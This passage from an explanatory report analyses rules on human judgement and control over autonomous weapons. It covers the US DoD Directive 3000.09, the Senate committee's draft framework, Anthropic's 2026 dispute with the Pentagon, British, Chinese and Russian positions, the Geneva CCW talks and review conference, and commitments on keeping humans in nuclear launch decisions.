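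The sentence is about how weapons are designed, and it covers commanders as well as operators. A commander can therefore supply the judgement by choosing an area, a period and a kind of target, and nobody has to look at the individual targets later. The rule would allow the earlier example, in which a drone attacks any vehicle of a certain description before dusk, if senior officials had approved the weapon and the commander's orders complied with the law of war.

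The U.S. Department of Defense press release *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* says the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. This helps explain why most of the detailed requirements concern testing and reliability. A weapon that works as its commander intended can meet these requirements even if no person decides on each target.

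One requirement comes close to demanding a decision during an attack. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. A swarm whose targets had scattered beyond its assigned area would have to break off or get that input. If jamming blocked contact with the operator, it would have to break off. This is the safer of the two rules discussed earlier for a machine that loses contact with its commander.

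The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cover understanding the system and being able to stop it, which are two of the five things an operator needs for real control. The directive's policy section sets no minimum time for a decision and does not protect an operator who refuses to fire.

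### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

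| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that fires only at targets its operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode that selects its own targets | Yes | The mode counts even if crews rarely use it |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | No | The directive exempts local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that defends a base by selecting people as targets | Yes | The exemption does not cover attacks on people |
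| Approved autonomous drone with a substantially different set of targets | Yes, again | The first approval did not cover the change |

The rule in the second row closes a gap by covering weapons that already have, or could easily gain, an automatic mode that crews leave switched off, as is the case with some weapons in Ukraine. An American programme to build such a weapon would need senior approval from the start. Commanders also need the same approval to modify an exempt weapon or use it outside the exemption.

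The exemptions match the military argument for speed quite closely. They cover supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones. For bases and crewed ships and vehicles, they apply only to attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in urgent cases. The officials review types of weapon rather than individual uses, so once they have approved a drone that hunts for trucks, a commander decides which road to send it to.

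The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, which was due that September. Because the directive is departmental policy, not law, the Pentagon can change the rule on human judgement without asking Congress.

### The Senate committee's framework

Congress may limit that freedom. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The framework would write the directive's review process into law and repeat its phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It would also add some content to the phrase. Weapons would have to:

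- allow human operators to supervise them, with enough monitoring data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

Even so, the framework would not require a person to approve each shot. People would have to be able to supervise the weapon and stop it, which gives them a veto. The framework would probably mainly affect weapons that nobody can reach after launch, such as the Russian drones without antennas. It would be hard to show that such a drone meets the requirement for intervention, though a lawyer might argue that a timer that ends the search is a method of termination.

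The records would be useful after an attack like the one on the Minab school, where the public still does not know what role software played. They would help less in judging the officer's part in the decision, because a log of the machine's logic does not show how long the officer looked at the result.

The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because serious errors may be too rare to measure. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 uses and comes close to doing so once in 100. After 200 uses, there is an 82% chance that it has never attacked the wrong target, but only a 13% chance that it has had no near misses.

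The committee behind these provisions broadly favours autonomous weapons. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. It also gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The requirement for realistic testing could become a formality if the office has too few people to run the tests.

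In early December 2026, Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill. A committee draft is not binding until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The gap in the American rule also led to a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and accepted that national defence might come to depend on them.

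The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful uses to allow. On autonomous weapons, the two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limit than about what it should be at the time. But "human involvement" is a loose standard, since a commander who only chooses the area is involved. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing would also disappear if tests showed that a model was reliable enough, whereas an objection based on the victim's dignity would remain.

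Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

### Britain, China and Russia

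Russia says human control is important for complying with the law of war, but it opposes new rules and wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Its delegate set out this position at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for a conference in Geneva, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under this position, Russia could say that choosing a petrol station as the target before launch is human control.

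Britain's 2022 defence policy on AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American word "appropriate", that phrase can cover a commander's decision before launch. At the September meeting, the British delegate praised the experts' work and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

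China has proposed a very narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and lists five features of the unacceptable kind. Such a weapon is lethal, has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, one with an off switch would not be banned. In September 2026 China's delegate supported further rules for new technologies, but only if they are agreed by consensus.

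| Country | What it accepts about human control | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate human judgement by commanders and operators | Prefers voluntary norms |
| Britain | Involvement that suits the context | Wants more work in Geneva |
| China | A ban on weapons that escape human control | Supports developing rules by consensus |
| Russia | Control in whatever form each state chooses | Sees no need |

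These positions differ little in practice. For example, a loitering munition might search for military trucks and have a working abort link. The United States could use it after a senior review, and Russia could use it under its own rules. It would not be "unacceptable" under China's definition, because an operator can stop it. Whether Britain could use it would depend on which road it searched, how long it searched and how likely it was to encounter civilians.

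### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties gave a group of government experts three years, from 2024 to 2026, to draw up the elements of an instrument, or agreement, "without prejudging its nature". The group met formally for 30 days. On the last day its chair proposed to "stop the clock", a way for diplomats to finish after a deadline, and the report is dated 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the report as a first step towards treaty talks.

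The report includes the description of lethal autonomous weapons discussed earlier, along with prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement for human judgement. The strongest prohibition in the draft was probably one the ICRC (2026) singled out in an August working paper. It would bar the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. That test would have been hard to meet for a drone that searches a busy road for an hour.

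How far the report requires human control is less clear. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group that week, Bonnie Docherty listed what the draft paragraph on the subject contained:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the scale, time, area, type of target and number of attacks;
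- an assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission's limits;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

None of these would have required a person to approve each attack. They resemble the limits a ship's officer might set on an automatic gun, plus a way to switch it off. The third might have had the most effect, because it would have stopped a weapon from widening its own search when it ran out of targets.

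The group's last-minute changes weakened this paragraph. Docherty had asked it to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) shows that several states had pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the previous session, in March. But the American and Turkish delegates gave the agreed wording as "control and human judgment". With this word order, a state could argue that a software limit counts as control, as long as a person exercised judgment at some point. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly, which would include a commander's decision before launch.

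Delegates at the preparatory meeting a week later also disagreed about how much practical detail the report still contained. The group's chair said it specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply them in practice. France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, so the third item on Docherty's list seems to have been removed or much weakened.

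The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and references to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for these cuts, but doesn't specify which state wanted which. If the United States wanted to remove the references to those four qualities, it opposed in Geneva something close to what it requires at home. Its directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and its AI principles include reliability and traceability.

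The report settles or nearly settles one point about definitions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put on record on the final afternoon that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks targets from a category counts as autonomous, even if a person entered the category, such as "fuel tankers". The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, had similarly included weapons whose operators set the parameters of the target.

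Even governments that accepted the text interpreted it in their own ways. Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and opposed using the report as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey's interpretation is compatible with delegation, and the report has no legal force to override it.

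### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty wanted to use the September report to start negotiations at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported in August.

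Support had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55% of its members. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The last figure is not quite comparable with the others because, according to JURIST, a legal news service, it includes states that were only open to negotiating.

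These majorities could not decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus and one objection is enough to block a decision. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
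| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 am | "elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Løvold favours a treaty and bases part of his account on what delegates said outside closed meetings. His account is stronger evidence of how the drafts changed than of each country's motives. JURIST confirms that the experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

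The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. In September its delegate had asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, smaller groups to discuss technical and legal questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The request is reasonable on some points, such as when a software update should trigger a new legal review, but it doesn't explain why negotiators could not settle those points while drafting a treaty.

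Russia argued that the law of war already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia is right that existing law forbids an indiscriminate attack whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But its argument fails on when a person must decide, because governments that all claim to follow existing law read it differently.

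The majority, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, bases its case for a treaty on that disagreement and argues that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. In September, Austria's delegate warned against a "myriad of national approaches" and said that more discussion without a negotiating goal would resolve nothing. A treaty could state whether a commander's order to attack any tanker on a road is enough. It would do less to restrain a government that intended to break it, because an outsider can hardly tell which mode a weapon is in.

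The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The wording of the new mandate supports a more modest claim of progress. The old mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", while the new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. States may therefore have a complete text to accept or reject in 2028, but any one of them could still stop it from becoming binding.

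Some supporters now want to negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Others, including South Africa and India, had warned in September that parallel talks would fragment the rules. A separate treaty could be stricter and quicker to negotiate, but it would probably begin without the United States and Russia, two of the countries whose weapons it would most need to cover. Voluntary agreements are not an obvious substitute. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries signed a blueprint for military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor.

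### Nuclear launch and the Trump–Xi talks

Governments' commitments to human decision-making are most explicit for nuclear weapons. The military arguments for delegating the decision to machines are weaker there, because no government needs to approve hundreds of nuclear targets a day and a mistake could kill millions of people. But the commitments differ in how much of the decision they cover.

| Source | Wording | What it covers |
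|---|---|---|
| The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | The information, the decision and the launch |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024, in the American account | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Senate Armed Services Committee, June 2026 | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision |

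Only the 2022 wording clearly covers the information a president receives, which may be the weakest point. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that software that combines many data sources may create "false confidence" in what leaders see. A president could personally order a launch in response to an attack that software had wrongly reported. The order would comply with the 2024 and 2026 wording because a person made the decision, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at a friendly aircraft.

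The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Under the committee's text, software could help choose what to strike as long as a person decided whether to strike. The committee's ban would still be stronger than the other two commitments in one respect, because it would be American law. The posture review is a policy that a later president can replace, and the statement with Xi has no means of enforcement.

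In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. Such an agreement would extend far beyond nuclear weapons, to every drone and air-defence battery that uses AI. But it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" but did not mention military decisions.

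Bessent's version also uses a weaker verb than the nuclear commitments do. Approving, vetoing or delegating a decision could each count as involvement, and without an agreed text neither government has to specify which it meant.
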